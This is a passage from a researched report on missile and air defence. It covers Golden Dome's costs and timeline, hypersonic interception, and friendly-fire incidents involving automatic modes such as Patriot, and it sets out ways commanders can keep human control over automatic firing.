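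The new date looks optimistic. A year earlier, Collins had said that 2032 was about the earliest the agency could manage. Northrop Grumman expects to reach its preliminary design review by 2028. If the next major review takes another 12 to 18 months, as is typical, the company would have perhaps two years to build the interceptor, test it in flight and deliver it. Money helps, but some steps still have to be done in order.

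### Golden Dome's aims, cost and schedule

Golden Dome is meant to protect the whole United States from hypersonic weapons, ballistic missiles, cruise missiles and drones, whichever country launches them. President Trump said in May 2025 that it would take about three years, cost $175 billion and be close to 100% effective. Published estimates differ widely, partly because they cover different things.

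| Author | Estimate | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| President Trump, May 2025 | $175 billion | The whole system, over about three years |
| US government, 2026 | $185 billion | The same, with $10 billion more to speed up space technology |
| Congressional Budget Office, May 2025 | About $542 billion over 20 years | A system of about 2,000 space-based interceptors |
| APS study, 2025 | About $1 trillion | Building 40,000 space-based interceptors and launching them once |
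| Todd Harrison, American Enterprise Institute | $252 billion to $3.6 trillion over 20 years | Golden Dome, from a limited version to a very extensive one |

Air & Space Forces Magazine gives $542 billion as an estimate for the whole project, but Lamb notes that it covers the space-based interceptors. General Michael Guetlein, who runs Golden Dome, objected that outside estimates were based on the cost of modernising older systems, which is not what his programme is doing. That might be a fair reply to some of Harrison's figures, but it doesn't apply to the Congressional Budget Office's estimate, since the United States has no older space-based interceptors to modernise.

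Guetlein told Congress that the technology exists to hit a missile from space as it climbs, but that he did not yet know whether it would work at scale or at an affordable price. If it doesn't, he said, "we will not produce it". Emil Michael's example of a missile that someone has to hit within 90 seconds of launch therefore depends on a weapon the United States may never buy.

Congress set aside about $25 billion for Golden Dome in 2025. Tom Karako, who directs CSIS's missile defence project, said at the CSIS event *Golden Dome One Year In* (2026) that by February 2026 the Pentagon had put "vanishingly little" of it on contract. Spending has picked up since. DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026) reported that in November the programme's deputy director, Marcia Holmes, argued that a temporary federal budget was not slowing the programme because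 it could use money Congress had already set aside.

By May 2028, three years after Trump's announcement, the Glide Phase Interceptor may only just have reached its preliminary design review. Golden Dome could have better sensors and software by then, and perhaps more SM-6 and Patriot interceptors, but it won't have the weapon the Pentagon is designing specifically for gliders.

### What the physicists and the programme's supporters dispute

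David Wright and Cameron Tracy, whose calculations appear in earlier sections, think existing interceptors might stop the slower gliders, but they object that each battery protects only a small area.

As a rough illustration, a battery that protects everything within 30 km covers about 2,800 square kilometres. Protecting all of Ukraine would take more than 200 batteries, even if their areas didn't overlap, and Ukraine had six. The United States without Alaska and Hawaii would need nearly 3,000. No country would try to protect all its territory, so somebody has to choose what to leave undefended. Retired Lieutenant General Dan Karbler, a former head of the Army's Space and Missile Defense Command, told the CSIS event that planners rank sites by how critical, vulnerable and replaceable they are and how likely an enemy is to attack them.

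Lamb focuses on long-range nuclear missiles, and mostly on intercepting them from space as they climb. An interceptor in orbit is usually over the wrong part of the Earth, so the defenders need a great many to have one in range when a missile takes off. By his figures, protecting the 48 contiguous states against a single solid-fuelled missile would take about 6,000 interceptors. Ten missiles launched from the same area at about the same time would require 60,000, or 180,000 to have three interceptors available for each missile. The attacker could also make interception harder by launching decoy rockets or building missiles whose engines burn for less time.

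If the defenders wait until the missile is in space, they have 20 to 30 minutes, but each warhead may have dozens of decoys around it. The existing American defence against such attacks has failed in about half its tests, and the Pentagon has never tested it against several warheads at once. Lamb concluded that there was no prospect of an effective defence against a strategic nuclear attack for the foreseeable future.

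These arguments are strong against Trump's claim of nearly 100% effectiveness, but weaker against a defence meant to stop only a few conventional hypersonic missiles heading for an air base or a port. A glider with a conventional warhead that gets through might destroy a hangar, while a single nuclear warhead could destroy a city, so a defence against nuclear missiles needs a much higher success rate.

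The CSIS speakers mostly defended the more modest version. Karako said Golden Dome "will ultimately be limited", as every weapon system is, and should supplement deterrence instead of replacing it. Karbler gave the example of China firing one missile at the United States to test its resolve before invading Taiwan. A defence that could stop that missile would give leaders time to decide how to react, and it would not need 60,000 interceptors in orbit.

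The record from Ukraine gives these supporters some evidence. Because Ukraine tends to stop either nearly all the missiles in an attack or none, a Russian planner can't rely on firing a few extra to make up for the average loss. RUSI argued that this matters little in Ukraine, where Russia can try again the next night, but could matter a great deal in a war with NATO, where Russia would need to be certain of destroying some targets early. A defence with an average success rate of 24% may therefore deter more than one would expect from that average. This holds only if the defender still has interceptors to fire, and it doesn't apply to gliders until somebody has shown that an interceptor can hit one.

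So the two sides disagree more about what the defence is for than about physics. Supporters don't defend the government's promise of near-perfect protection, and their case would be stronger if the government dropped it.

### Is slow approval one of the main obstacles?

A human in the loop does not seem to be too slow for intercepting the missiles that have reached Ukraine. The main obstacles are shortages of interceptors and batteries, followed by the missiles' manoeuvres and possibly their decoys. For hypersonic gliders, the United States first has to show that an interceptor can hit one.

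The officials have a stronger case on interception during the climb. Guetlein told Congress that the short time for decisions makes it particularly hard. Lamb allows 30 seconds to detect the launch, 15 to calculate the missile's initial path and 30 to identify the missile and decide whether it is a test, a space launch or an attack. The interceptor can leave only after these steps, 75 seconds after the launch. The rockets that carry gliders of the type Wright and Tracy studied burn for about 90 seconds, which leaves the interceptor about 15 seconds. At 5 km/s, it could travel about 75 km in that time.

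If software could identify the missile instantly, the interceptor would have 45 seconds and could travel 225 km. It could then cover about nine times the area, so the defenders might need only about a ninth as many interceptors in orbit. This reduction is a rough upper limit, because it ignores the time an interceptor needs to accelerate and the height it has to descend. It also assumes automation would save the whole 30 seconds, most of which is spent working out what the missile is. Better satellites could also save some of the first 45 seconds without changing how the decision is made.

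Lamb accepts that a defence this fast would need a lot of automation, and considers that a reason not to build it. A system with tens of seconds to tell a space launch from an attack might make a mistake during a crisis and start a nuclear war. Michael considers interception in space low-risk, but doesn't account for how Russia or China would react if the United States shot down a rocket that wasn't part of an attack.

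Karbler came closest to blaming approval for delays in other kinds of air defence. He told the CSIS event that a threat sometimes "pops up" without warning, and that the rules have to push authority down to the lowest possible level. That would let a more junior person give permission, which can save minutes while keeping a human in the loop.

None of the accounts from Ukraine or the Middle East describes a missile that got through because a crew was still waiting for permission to fire. This is limited evidence that human approval is fast enough, because air forces don't publish how long their crews take. Patriot also has an automatic mode, in which it fires without waiting for approval.

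## What has happened when air defences could fire automatically?

Engineers at Bell Laboratories and MIT built the first automatic air defence system, the Mark 56, during the Second World War, according to *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), a survey by SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. SIPRI found that at least 89 countries had such systems, and that 63 of those countries had more than one type. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021), a study of 28 air defence systems and several accidents, still used the figure of 89, and there doesn't seem to be a newer worldwide count. But a country that owns such a system may not use its automatic mode, and armed forces say little about when their crews switch it on.

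### What the automatic modes do

Phalanx, the last-ditch gun on US warships, uses a few simple tests to select targets. According to SIPRI, its computer checks whether an object is getting closer, whether it is on course to hit the ship, and how fast it is moving. The gun fires only at objects within a speed range that the crew can adjust. The crew also decides when to activate the gun and can stop it at any time.

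These tests rule out an airliner that is flying away or passing well to one side, but not a friendly jet flying fast and straight at the ship. Many longer-range systems reduce this risk with identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment, which sends a coded radio signal and waits for the right reply. SIPRI notes that IFF is uncommon on close-in guns. IFF also can't prove that an aircraft is hostile, since a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder doesn't reply either.

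Aegis, the combat system on American cruisers and destroyers, covers a large area and can fire missiles at many kinds of target. In full automatic mode, it can detect a target and fire on it without human action, but SIPRI reports that crews reserve this mode for self-defence against anti-ship cruise missiles. For other targets, someone on board normally has to decide whether to fire.

Patriot has two modes. In semi-automatic mode, the computer tracks and classifies objects, but an operator has to authorise each shot. In automatic mode, the system fires unless the operator stops it. The operator can also abort a missile in flight. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), an Army psychologist who had worked on the system for more than 35 years, criticised the automatic mode as mostly all-or-nothing, because operators have few chances to influence what it does once it is on.

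The engineers had adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Very little else flies there, and a country under nuclear attack would accept a high risk of mistakes. Patriot works much lower down, among friendly jets and airliners. Hawley says the Army therefore told crews at first not to use the automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when crews needed it against Iraqi Scud missiles.

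### The British Tornado

On the night of 22 March 2003, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when an American Patriot battery shot it down, killing both men on board. Patriot's software had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar signals, so the battery's crew thought a missile was coming for them. They queried the aircraft's identification friend or foe (IFF) system and got no reply.

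Caplin (2004), then a British defence minister, told Parliament that there was no single cause. The Tornado's IFF had failed, though FlightGlobal (2004) reported that it had appeared to be working to the crew. The software's criteria were also too broad. Bode and Watts explain that the criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world rather than the ones Iraq was known to have.

According to FlightGlobal, the battery was in "autonomous mode". This means that it was working without its usual communications equipment, not that it was firing by itself. According to the British findings that Bode and Watts quote, the crew had about a minute to decide and launched the missile. This suggests that a person approved the shot, although Hawley blames both 2003 shootings on the Army's reliance on automatic operation.

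If so, there was a human in the loop, and a minute was plenty of time to press a button or not. But the crew had nothing to check the computer against. The software supplied the label, the lack of an IFF reply seemed to confirm it, and the battery was cut off from others who might have recognised the jet. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command found the crew had acted within the rules and had not been negligent. That may be fair to the crew, but it means operators could follow the rules and still shoot down a friendly aircraft.

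### The US Navy F/A-18

The Army responded to the first shooting by adding a human check, and the check failed eleven days later. Hawley explains that commanders left Patriot in automatic mode but took the launchers off ready status. No launcher could fire until someone returned it to ready status, which was supposed to give people a second look.

On 2 April, radar interference created a false track of a ballistic missile. The officer in charge at battalion headquarters gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so making the launchers ready was the same as ordering them to fire. An interceptor flew to where the missile should have been, switched on its own seeker and found a US Navy F/A-18 instead. It killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

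An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not aborting the interceptor in flight. Hawley thought this was unwarranted because the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do. Hawley also doubted that they knew they were shooting at an aircraft. A separate military investigation partly blamed operators at two Patriot batteries, according to a 2004 article by Thomas Ricks reproduced in the AI Incident Database. The military took more than 20 months to release the findings.

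The officer had the authority to prevent the launch and made a decision, but did not realise what it would do. Requiring human approval only works if the person approving knows what the machine will do next.

### Nine missiles and 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, called Patriot's missile defence in the 2003 war a substantial success. Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended. The panel counted eight of the engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success, and none of the missiles did damage.

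However, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, more than 4,000 for every missile. If the software mistook one sortie in a thousand for a missile, it would raise 41 false alarms along with the nine real ones. A crew that fired at every alarm would be wrong about 80% of the time, so automatic firing would be a terrible choice. In an attack with 100 missiles and only 100 friendly sorties, the same software would be expected to raise 0.1 false alarms, and automatic firing would be reasonable.

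Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft in 41,000 sorties, or about one in 20,000, which is much better than one in a thousand. But these were two of its only 11 engagements (18%), because there were so few real targets. The Defense Science Board similarly said that Patriot's "largely automatic" procedures were designed for heavy missile attacks and were a poor match for this war. It recommended more operator control, better IFF and better links between systems. IFF had performed badly in many earlier exercises, and the panel was puzzled that nobody had fixed it.

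### Why the crews didn't catch the errors

The US Army more or less taught Patriot crews automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it. Bode and Watts report that the British Ministry of Defence found the crews were trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

Some of that trust came from Patriot's exaggerated record against Scuds in 1991. Hawley says the Army was so pleased with Patriot after that war that it became complacent and relied too much on the automatic mode. A later congressional report found that Patriot had destroyed less than 9% of the Scuds, according to Bode and Watts. Hawley also mentions reports of near misses with friendly aircraft in that war. He warned of the dangers in a 1992 paper, and a member of the later investigation team said that in it Hawley had predicted everything that went wrong in 2003.

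The Army also reduced crews' training and experience between the two wars, on the assumption that a more automatic system can be run by less skilled people. The officer who decided to fire at the Tornado was a 22-year-old second lieutenant who had just finished training. Hawley thinks automation calls for more skilled operators, because the software handles the ordinary cases and leaves them only the strange ones, which take the most skill. Operators get little practice at identifying aircraft because the software usually does it for them, and simulators seldom reproduce the extreme situations in which they would have to do it themselves.

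Operators also find it hard to stay alert. Major General Michael Vane, who ran the Army's air defence centre, described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". During that minute, the operator must notice that something is wrong, work out what is in the sky and decide whether to overrule the computer. An operator who had been doing the identification all along would already know much of this.

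Crews can therefore be formally supervising a system while having almost no control over it. According to Hawley, the American requirement for "positive human control" has never had a clear definition, and officials treat it as met even if it means little more than a "warm body" at the console. The Army has since taught crews that the system can be wrong and how to question its classifications. But Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar mistakes still happened in tests, especially in situations the crews hadn't trained for.

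Bode and Watts argue that this problem extends well beyond Patriot. They list several close-in systems that can go from detection to firing in about six seconds, and ask how anyone could deliberate in that time. This is a good objection to calling the operator a real check, but weaker evidence that the machine has to fire so quickly, since six seconds is the system's reaction time, not the target's arrival time. If a sea-skimming missile comes over the horizon 90 seconds away and the gun or launcher is ready after six, most of that time is still unused. In such a case, the operator loses the chance to object because of how the machine is set, not because of the missile's speed.

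Bode and Watts also argue that decades of such systems have made a very small human role seem normal, without any government openly deciding that it should be. This is plausible because the changes came through a series of software updates. But they chose their cases because something had gone badly wrong, so we can't tell from them how often operators caught an error in time. In some of the cases, the automatic mode may not have been on.

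### What people get wrong by themselves

The worst mistake on an Aegis ship was a human decision. On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. Aegis correctly showed the airliner climbing, but the crew mistook it for an Iranian F-14 fighter and told the captain that it was descending towards the ship.

The display made the mistake easier. Aegis had changed the airliner's track number from 4474 to 4131, and 4474 had gone to an American jet landing on a carrier. The captain didn't know about the change, and anyone who looked up the old number could have seen an aircraft losing height. Bode and Watts report that no senior officer checked the right track, which would have shown the airliner climbing.

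The ship was in the middle of a skirmish with Iranian gunboats, and its captain decided to fire about four minutes after the airliner appeared on radar. The frigate USS Sides had less advanced equipment but the same radar data in the same few minutes. Its captain didn't fire, because the aircraft wasn't behaving like a combat aircraft. There was therefore enough time for another crew to make the right decision.

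A year earlier, the captain of the American frigate USS Stark had made the opposite mistake. His ship tracked an Iraqi jet for an hour, and he decided not to engage it. The jet hit the ship with two missiles and killed 37 sailors. The Navy then gave its captains in the region more freedom to fire first, and the Vincennes was operating under those rules. With the same information, making crews less likely to hold fire too long usually makes them more likely to shoot too soon, and vice versa. Software has the same tradeoff, because broader criteria for firing lead it to target more missiles but also more friendly jets.

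The table compares these cases with other well-known ones. The Dhahran figure comes from the congressional auditors' report that The Register (2004) reprinted, and the details of the airliner cases come from Bode and Watts.

| Incident | Deaths | What went wrong | Who or what fired |
|---|---|---|---|
| USS Stark, 1987 | 37 | The captain held fire at a jet that then attacked | Nobody |
| Iran Air 655, 1988 | 290 | The crew misread correct data | A person |
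| Dhahran barracks, 1991 | 28 | A software fault stopped Patriot from tracking a Scud | Nobody |
| British Tornado, 2003 | 2 | Software classified a jet as a missile | Probably a person |
| US Navy F/A-18, 2003 | 1 | Software tracked a missile that didn't exist | Patriot, after an order that the officer misunderstood |
| Malaysia Airlines 17, 2014 | 298 | A Buk missile crew in Ukraine, working without its usual radar and command vehicles, probably took the airliner for a military transport | Unknown |
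| Ukraine International 752, 2020 | 176 | An Iranian crew took the airliner for a cruise missile | Probably a person |
| USS Gettysburg, 2024 | 0 | The crew took friendly jets for missiles | Apparently a person |

People seem to have made most of the deadliest errors here, but that doesn't show that automatic firing is safer. Crews use it less often and for fewer kinds of target, and nobody has published the number of hours or engagements in each mode. The death tolls also depend heavily on which aircraft happened to be hit, because airliners carry far more people than fighters.

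Flight 752 is the case in the table that best fits the claim that people are too slow. Iran expected a counterattack because it had just fired missiles at bases in Iraq that housed American troops. Its air defence network had warned crews several times that cruise missiles were on the way. According to the Iranian commander, the operator of a Tor missile system tried to get permission to fire but couldn't get through, and had about ten seconds to decide. He shot the plane down, killing everyone on board.

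But a faster decision would not have helped the passengers, because the operator needed more time, a working radio or access to civilian flight data. Software might even have done better, since an airliner flies so differently from a cruise missile that the system probably wouldn't have classified it as one. Bode and Watts take this mismatch as a sign that the crew was firing manually, though they acknowledge that the mode is uncertain.

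### USS Gettysburg and the Gulf in 2026

The USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea in December 2024 and narrowly missed a second, but no one was killed. The cruiser had been there for about a week, and its carrier group had just carried out its first strike on Houthi positions. The jets appeared on the ship's screens as "unknown", and the crew believed they were anti-ship cruise missiles, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025).

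The investigation's wording suggests that a person made the decision, but with poor information. The correct answer was on the screen aboard the Vincennes, whereas the Gettysburg's equipment had failed to identify the jets as friendly. The Navy later spent $55 million correcting faults in Aegis. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) describes a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment behind the quick series of errors that night. In a statement quoted by Janes, the U.S. Navy also blamed poor cohesion in the carrier group and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, meaning that people who might have challenged the decision didn't do so strongly enough.

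The war with Iran has brought more such losses. Kuwaiti air defences shot down three American F-15E fighters in March 2026 (Toropin, *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East*, 2026). CBS News reported in *Pilot of fighter jet downed over Iran was previously shot down* (2026) that the pilot of one of them was shot down again over Iran about a month later. No findings on the Kuwaiti case appear to be public, so it isn't known whether the defences were in an automatic mode.

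On 4 December another American aircraft brought down a US F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz. Two days later the military gave "incorrect targeting" as its preliminary explanation, with the full investigation still under way (Pitas and Lang, 2026, *Another American aircraft brought down US F-16 jet near Strait of Hormuz*). A Pentagon spokesman said the same day that the Pentagon would now use that phrase instead of "friendly fire". The phrase is no more informative, since it doesn't distinguish a pilot's mistake from a faulty track or a failed transponder.

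Neither case is evidence for or against automatic firing until investigators publish more. The F-16 case also isn't about a ship or a missile battery.

### What automatic firing has saved

Nobody has a good count of the lives that automatic air defences have saved, because that would require knowing where each intercepted missile would have landed. A single missile can kill many people. In 1991 a Scud killed 28 Americans in a barracks at Dhahran after a fault in Patriot's weapons control computer stopped the battery from intercepting it. In 2003 Patriot stopped eight or nine missiles and killed three friendly airmen. Some of those missiles might have hit nothing, but Patriot probably saved more people than it killed.

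It is harder to say how much of this required firing without approval. Hawley says that engaging a ballistic missile is too complex and too quick for a person to take part in directly, and that it needs more automation than the semi-automatic mode provides. But much of that complexity is in tracking and guidance rather than in the decision to launch.

The closest thing to a test of whether human approval is too slow came after the F/A-18 shooting, when the Air Force stopped Patriot crews from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley thought this effectively removed Patriot from combat, because there is often too little time to ask a distant headquarters about a ballistic missile. Iraq fired no more missiles that Patriot had to stop, so his view was never tested. His objection also wouldn't apply if an officer in the battery could give permission.

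Despite making these criticisms, Hawley supports near-autonomous operation against a large ballistic missile attack. Operators could be overwhelmed if they had to approve each shot, or if they only supervised but kept interfering because they didn't trust the system. An essay in War on the Rocks argues more generally that having a human in the loop sometimes produces worse results than having none, and gives ship self-defence systems as an example.

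This is persuasive for a gun like Phalanx when a missile is seconds away. An object flying very fast at a warship from close range has few innocent explanations, and the whole crew could die if the ship doesn't fire. It is much less persuasive for a Patriot battery with many friendly aircraft overhead. The record supports automatic firing most strongly where real targets are common, harmless objects look different from them, and the crew has been able to keep friendly aircraft away. A warship in the Red Sea may meet those conditions one night and not the next, depending on whether its carrier's jets are returning.

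### Could automatic defences start a war?

Most of the accidents so far have been friendly fire or have killed civilians. Paul Scharre, who helped write the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, worries about what happens when automatic systems on two opposing sides react to each other. He calls this a "flash war", after the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010, when trading programs helped drive prices down within minutes. No one has the power to halt a battle the way an exchange can halt trading.

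Suppose two navies face each other in a strait, and one navy's drone strays too close to the other's ship. The ship's gun shoots it down. If the first navy's software counts this as an attack and automatically fires a missile at the ship, the second navy's software may fire at the launcher. Each side's firing rules might look reasonable to the people who approved them, but together they start a battle over a stray drone before either commander has worked out what happened.

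RAND reported in 2020 that the speed of autonomous systems led to unintended escalation in its wargame of a crisis in East Asia. The result shows how experienced players think such a crisis could go wrong, but a single game with imagined weapons can't establish how likely such escalation is.

The main reply is that purely defensive systems stop the escalation. If the ship's gun can only shoot at things that are about to hit the ship, and the other side's defences have the same limit, the exchange in the strait ends with one lost drone. Shooting down a missile kills nobody and doesn't threaten the launcher, so the other side has less reason to respond. The dangerous step in the example is the automatic counterattack, and neither Phalanx nor a Patriot battery can counterattack a distant launcher.

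This reply is strong as long as the target really is a missile, but weaker after a mistake like the one in 2003. If the jet that Patriot shot down had belonged to a hostile country that wasn't yet at war, its government might well have seen the shooting as the first attack. Lamb's warning about intercepting rockets from space is based on the same risk.

Defences can also provoke an attack without firing. On 25 March 2003 an automated American Patriot battery locked its radar onto an American F-16. The pilot's equipment warned him, and he quickly fired at the battery, believing it was an enemy missile system. A person made the decision to fire, so keeping a person in the loop would not have been enough to prevent the attack.

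People can also widen a fight without automation. The captain of the Vincennes shot down an airliner during a skirmish with gunboats, without any automatic firing, and the Iranian crew in 2020 fired because it was expecting an American attack. Automation adds another danger, that a system may fire again before anyone has recognised that its first shot was a mistake. That danger is small for a gun that can only defend its own ship, and much larger for a system that also fires back at whoever seems to have attacked.

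## How can people keep control without approving every shot?

An officer who has no time to approve each shot can still decide beforehand what the defence may fire at, where, for how long and how many times. During the attack, the officer can approve targets in groups, block a single shot or switch the system off. SIPRI's *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a joint report with the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), sorts such controls into three types: limits on the weapon (such as the types of target it may attack), limits on its operating environment, and human supervision.

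### Permission before the attack

Pre-authorisation lets a system fire at a defined class of target within a defined area and period. A base commander might allow it to fire up to 60 shots between 10 p.m. and 4 a.m. at small drones that are within 5 km of the base and heading towards it.

The shot limit contains the damage from a fault. If a bad sensor reports many false tracks, the system stops after 60 shots instead of emptying every launcher. An attacker can use up those shots with decoys, so someone has to be ready to authorise more.

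The time limit matters because the commander can't foresee everything that will fly near the base. Suppose a friendly aircraft enters the zone without warning once every 100 hours on average. The chance of such a visit is about 6% during a six-hour permission and about 0.2% during a ten-minute one. The commander could therefore write the permission in the afternoon but activate it only when a raid appears on radar.

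On US warships, the crew can load rules of this kind, which the Navy calls "doctrine", into the combat system. The U.S. Department of Defense's *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, a Navy specification, describes how people enter them by hand to "adjust and select automated system reactions". A rule might make the computer engage anything that flies towards the ship below 50 metres at more than 250 m/s, including anything the officer forgot to exclude.

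### Hold, tight and free

Air defence units also work under standing orders about what they may shoot at. The U.S. Army's *FM 3-01* (2020), a field manual on air defence, defines three. Under "weapons hold", a unit may fire only in self-defence or on a higher commander's order. Under "weapons tight", the normal status, it may fire only at targets identified as hostile. Under "weapons free", it may fire at anything it hasn't positively identified as friendly.

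A commander can set a different weapons control status for each type of aircraft or block of airspace. Small drones below 300 metres could be under weapons free while everything else stays under weapons hold. These orders apply whether a person or a computer fires, so they can limit an automatic system too.

Weapons tight protects friendly aircraft less than its name suggests. The manual lists failing to give the right friendly identification code as one example of a reason to declare an aircraft hostile, and a friendly helicopter with a broken transponder could meet that criterion. Ballistic missiles are easier to classify because nothing else follows the same path, and the manual advises basing the rules for them on trajectory.

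Orders can also go out of date. If a unit loses all contact with headquarters, its commander carries on under the last rules and weapons status received. Headquarters may then learn that friendly jets are coming back early but have no way to tell the unit.

### Approving a raid, vetoing a shot and stopping everything

One approval can cover a whole raid. For example, an operator looks at 40 tracks on a screen, judges that they are all hostile drones and approves firing at all of them. Robert Work, US deputy secretary of defense from 2014 to 2017, argues in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021) that once a person has approved an attack on a specific group, the weapon can pick targets within it without further approval. The argument is convincing if the approval covers only those 40 tracks. If the software can add a 41st track that appears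 a minute later, the weapon could fire at something no person has checked, such as a helicopter.

Under a veto, the system shows its intended target, counts down and fires unless the operator objects. Naval commanders already use a similar arrangement among themselves. The Heritage Foundation's *Improving Aegis Ballistic Missile Defense Command and Control* describes "command by negation", in which a subordinate acts without waiting for approval and a superior steps in only to change or stop the action. This decentralised approach suits ships with only seconds to engage.

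Patriot and THAAD crews could veto a single target with the order "engage hold", which stops the system from automatically engaging a specified track. Crews mainly use it to avoid firing twice at the same missile. It doesn't stop interceptors that are already in the air, and neither does "cease fire". Only "hold fire", an emergency order, requires the crew to stop missiles in flight, if that is technically possible. An operator who has just recognised a friendly jet therefore has to choose the right one of three similar-sounding orders. In 2003, a misunderstood order led to the death of a US Navy pilot.

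Switching off the whole system prevents further mistakes but can't undo the first one. Crews may also hesitate to do it during a raid because this also stops the correct shots, so a veto on a single track is much easier to use.

### Changing the level of automation

A crew that can handle three drones by hand may need automatic firing against forty. In *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*, a paper for NATO's Joint Air Power Competence Centre, Cowen and Williams (2021) proposed "variable autonomy" to deal with such changes, mainly with hypersonic weapons in mind. They preferred "management by consent", where the machine waits for a person to agree. They would accept "management by exception", where the machine acts unless someone objects, only when almost no time is left.

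In the earlier example of a missile at 2 km/s, a crew that detects it at 400 km has more than two minutes, which is enough for consent. A crew that detects it at 150 km has 17 seconds, including tracking time. The same battery could reasonably use consent for a missile detected at 400 km and exception for one detected at 150 km, so the level of automation should depend on the target as well as the general threat.

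Somebody has to decide when to switch from human approval to automatic fire. If an operator needs five seconds per approval, the crew falls behind once more than 12 targets a minute need one. Software could detect this sooner than a busy operator. But if it can also switch itself to automatic, an enemy can remove human approval by sending enough decoys, perhaps just as friendly aircraft are returning. It would be safer for the commander to set the highest level of automation allowed that night and let the software choose only below it. Work points out that Patriot and Aegis can return quickly to human control, which is especially important when friendly aircraft are in the area.

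Cowen and Williams also worried about "brittle" automation, which silently compensates for a problem and then suddenly fails. Their example is an uncrewed boat that raises its engine power because seaweed has fouled the propeller. The operator should learn of this while the engine still has power to spare. In air defence, the equivalent might be software that fills the gaps in a failing radar's tracks. They suggest that the system warn the crew and reduce its own automation. That is sensible on a quiet night, but during a raid it would add to the crew's work when they are already busy.

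The paper is a proposal with no test results. In the planned experiments, experts would choose between computer-generated strike plans, so designers would learn little about how late someone can veto a shot at an incoming missile.

### An airbase at night

Suppose 40 drones approach an airbase at 50 m/s and the radar detects them 5 km away. The base has interceptor drones that fly at 80 m/s and a gun for anything that gets close. All figures in this example are illustrative.

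The commander first needs a defined area. The U.S. Air Force's *Point Defense of Air Bases* (2025) describes a "base defense zone", which extends only as far as the base's short-range weapons can reach. The zone has set procedures for entering and leaving it and for identifying friendly aircraft. The base commander can fire within it if higher commanders have delegated the authority.

The table gives one possible set of rules for this zone. The system may fire by itself only if everything in the left column is true. Anything in the right column makes it hold fire and ask a person.

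| Fire automatically if all of these are true | Ask a person if any of these is true |
|---|---|
| The commander has activated the permission | The permission has expired, or the system has used its 60 shots |
| The object is inside the zone and below 300 metres | The object is on a friendly entry route |
| It is flying towards the base at 30–65 m/s | It is circling, leaving, or flying slower or faster |
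| Radar and camera both classify it as a small drone | Radar and camera disagree, or the object is larger |
| It sends no friendly code and matches no planned flight | A code or flight plan suggests it may be friendly |
| No friendly aircraft is near it or the line of fire | A friendly aircraft is too close |
| All sensors are working normally | A sensor fails, or the number of tracks jumps implausibly |

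The system could still give the operator a veto over the targets in the left column. The drones reach the base 100 seconds after detection. If tracking and identification take 15 seconds, 85 remain. To meet a drone 1 km out, an interceptor has to launch at least 32.5 seconds before the drone would reach the base, so the operator can have about 52 seconds to veto the shot. A veto that long leaves time for only one shot at each drone.

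To leave time to notice a miss, which takes five seconds here, and fire again, the crew has to launch the first interceptor at least 61 seconds before the drone would arrive. The veto can then last at most 24 seconds. If each shot has a 70% chance of success and the base can launch enough interceptors at once, two shots at each drone stop an average of 36 of the 40, and one shot stops 28. In this example, a 20-second veto therefore lets no extra drones through, but a 30-second veto leaves time for only one shot at each drone and lets about eight more through.

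The crew could instead launch the interceptors as soon as it has identified the drones, then use the about 33 seconds of flight to check the targets and recall any interceptors sent by mistake.

The gun leaves much less time. A drone that first appears from behind a hill 1.5 km away is 30 seconds from the base. Suppose identification takes 10 seconds, the gun needs 5 seconds per target, and it has to finish before the drone is within 500 metres, which is 10 seconds from the base. That leaves 5 seconds for a veto if there is one drone and no time if there are two. The commander has to decide beforehand whether the gun may fire by itself in that case.

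Even the 24-second veto is too short for one person to check every track. With 40 tracks, the operator has 0.6 seconds for each. If a check takes five seconds, the operator can complete only four. The veto is useful only if the software picks out the few doubtful tracks. If it picks out three of the 40, the operator has eight seconds for each.

This arrangement could fail in fog, because if the cameras can't see, every track fails the test in the fourth row and goes to the operator. The commander therefore also has to decide in advance whether to fire on a target that nobody has time to check, which would help protect the people on the base but could bring down a friendly aircraft.

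The next table shows what each tool would do for this base.

| Tool | Mistake it can prevent | Mistake it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Permission for one class of target | Firing at a jet or an airliner | Firing at a friendly drone of the same class |
| Limit on place | Firing at traffic outside the zone | Firing at a friendly aircraft that strays inside |
| Limits on time and shots | Firing after the raid, or endlessly at false tracks | Any mistake made within the limits |
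| Weapons tight | Firing at something merely because it is unknown | Firing at a friendly aircraft that meets the hostile criteria |
| Rules loaded in advance | Rushed or inconsistent choices | Mishandling a case nobody thought of |
| Approval of a whole raid | Firing at a raid that a person can see is false | Firing at a friendly aircraft mixed in with the drones |
| Veto | Any mistake the operator notices in time | Any mistake the operator misses |
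| Variable automation | Firing automatically when there is time to ask | Switching too late, or because of decoys |
| Shutdown | A second mistake | The first mistake |

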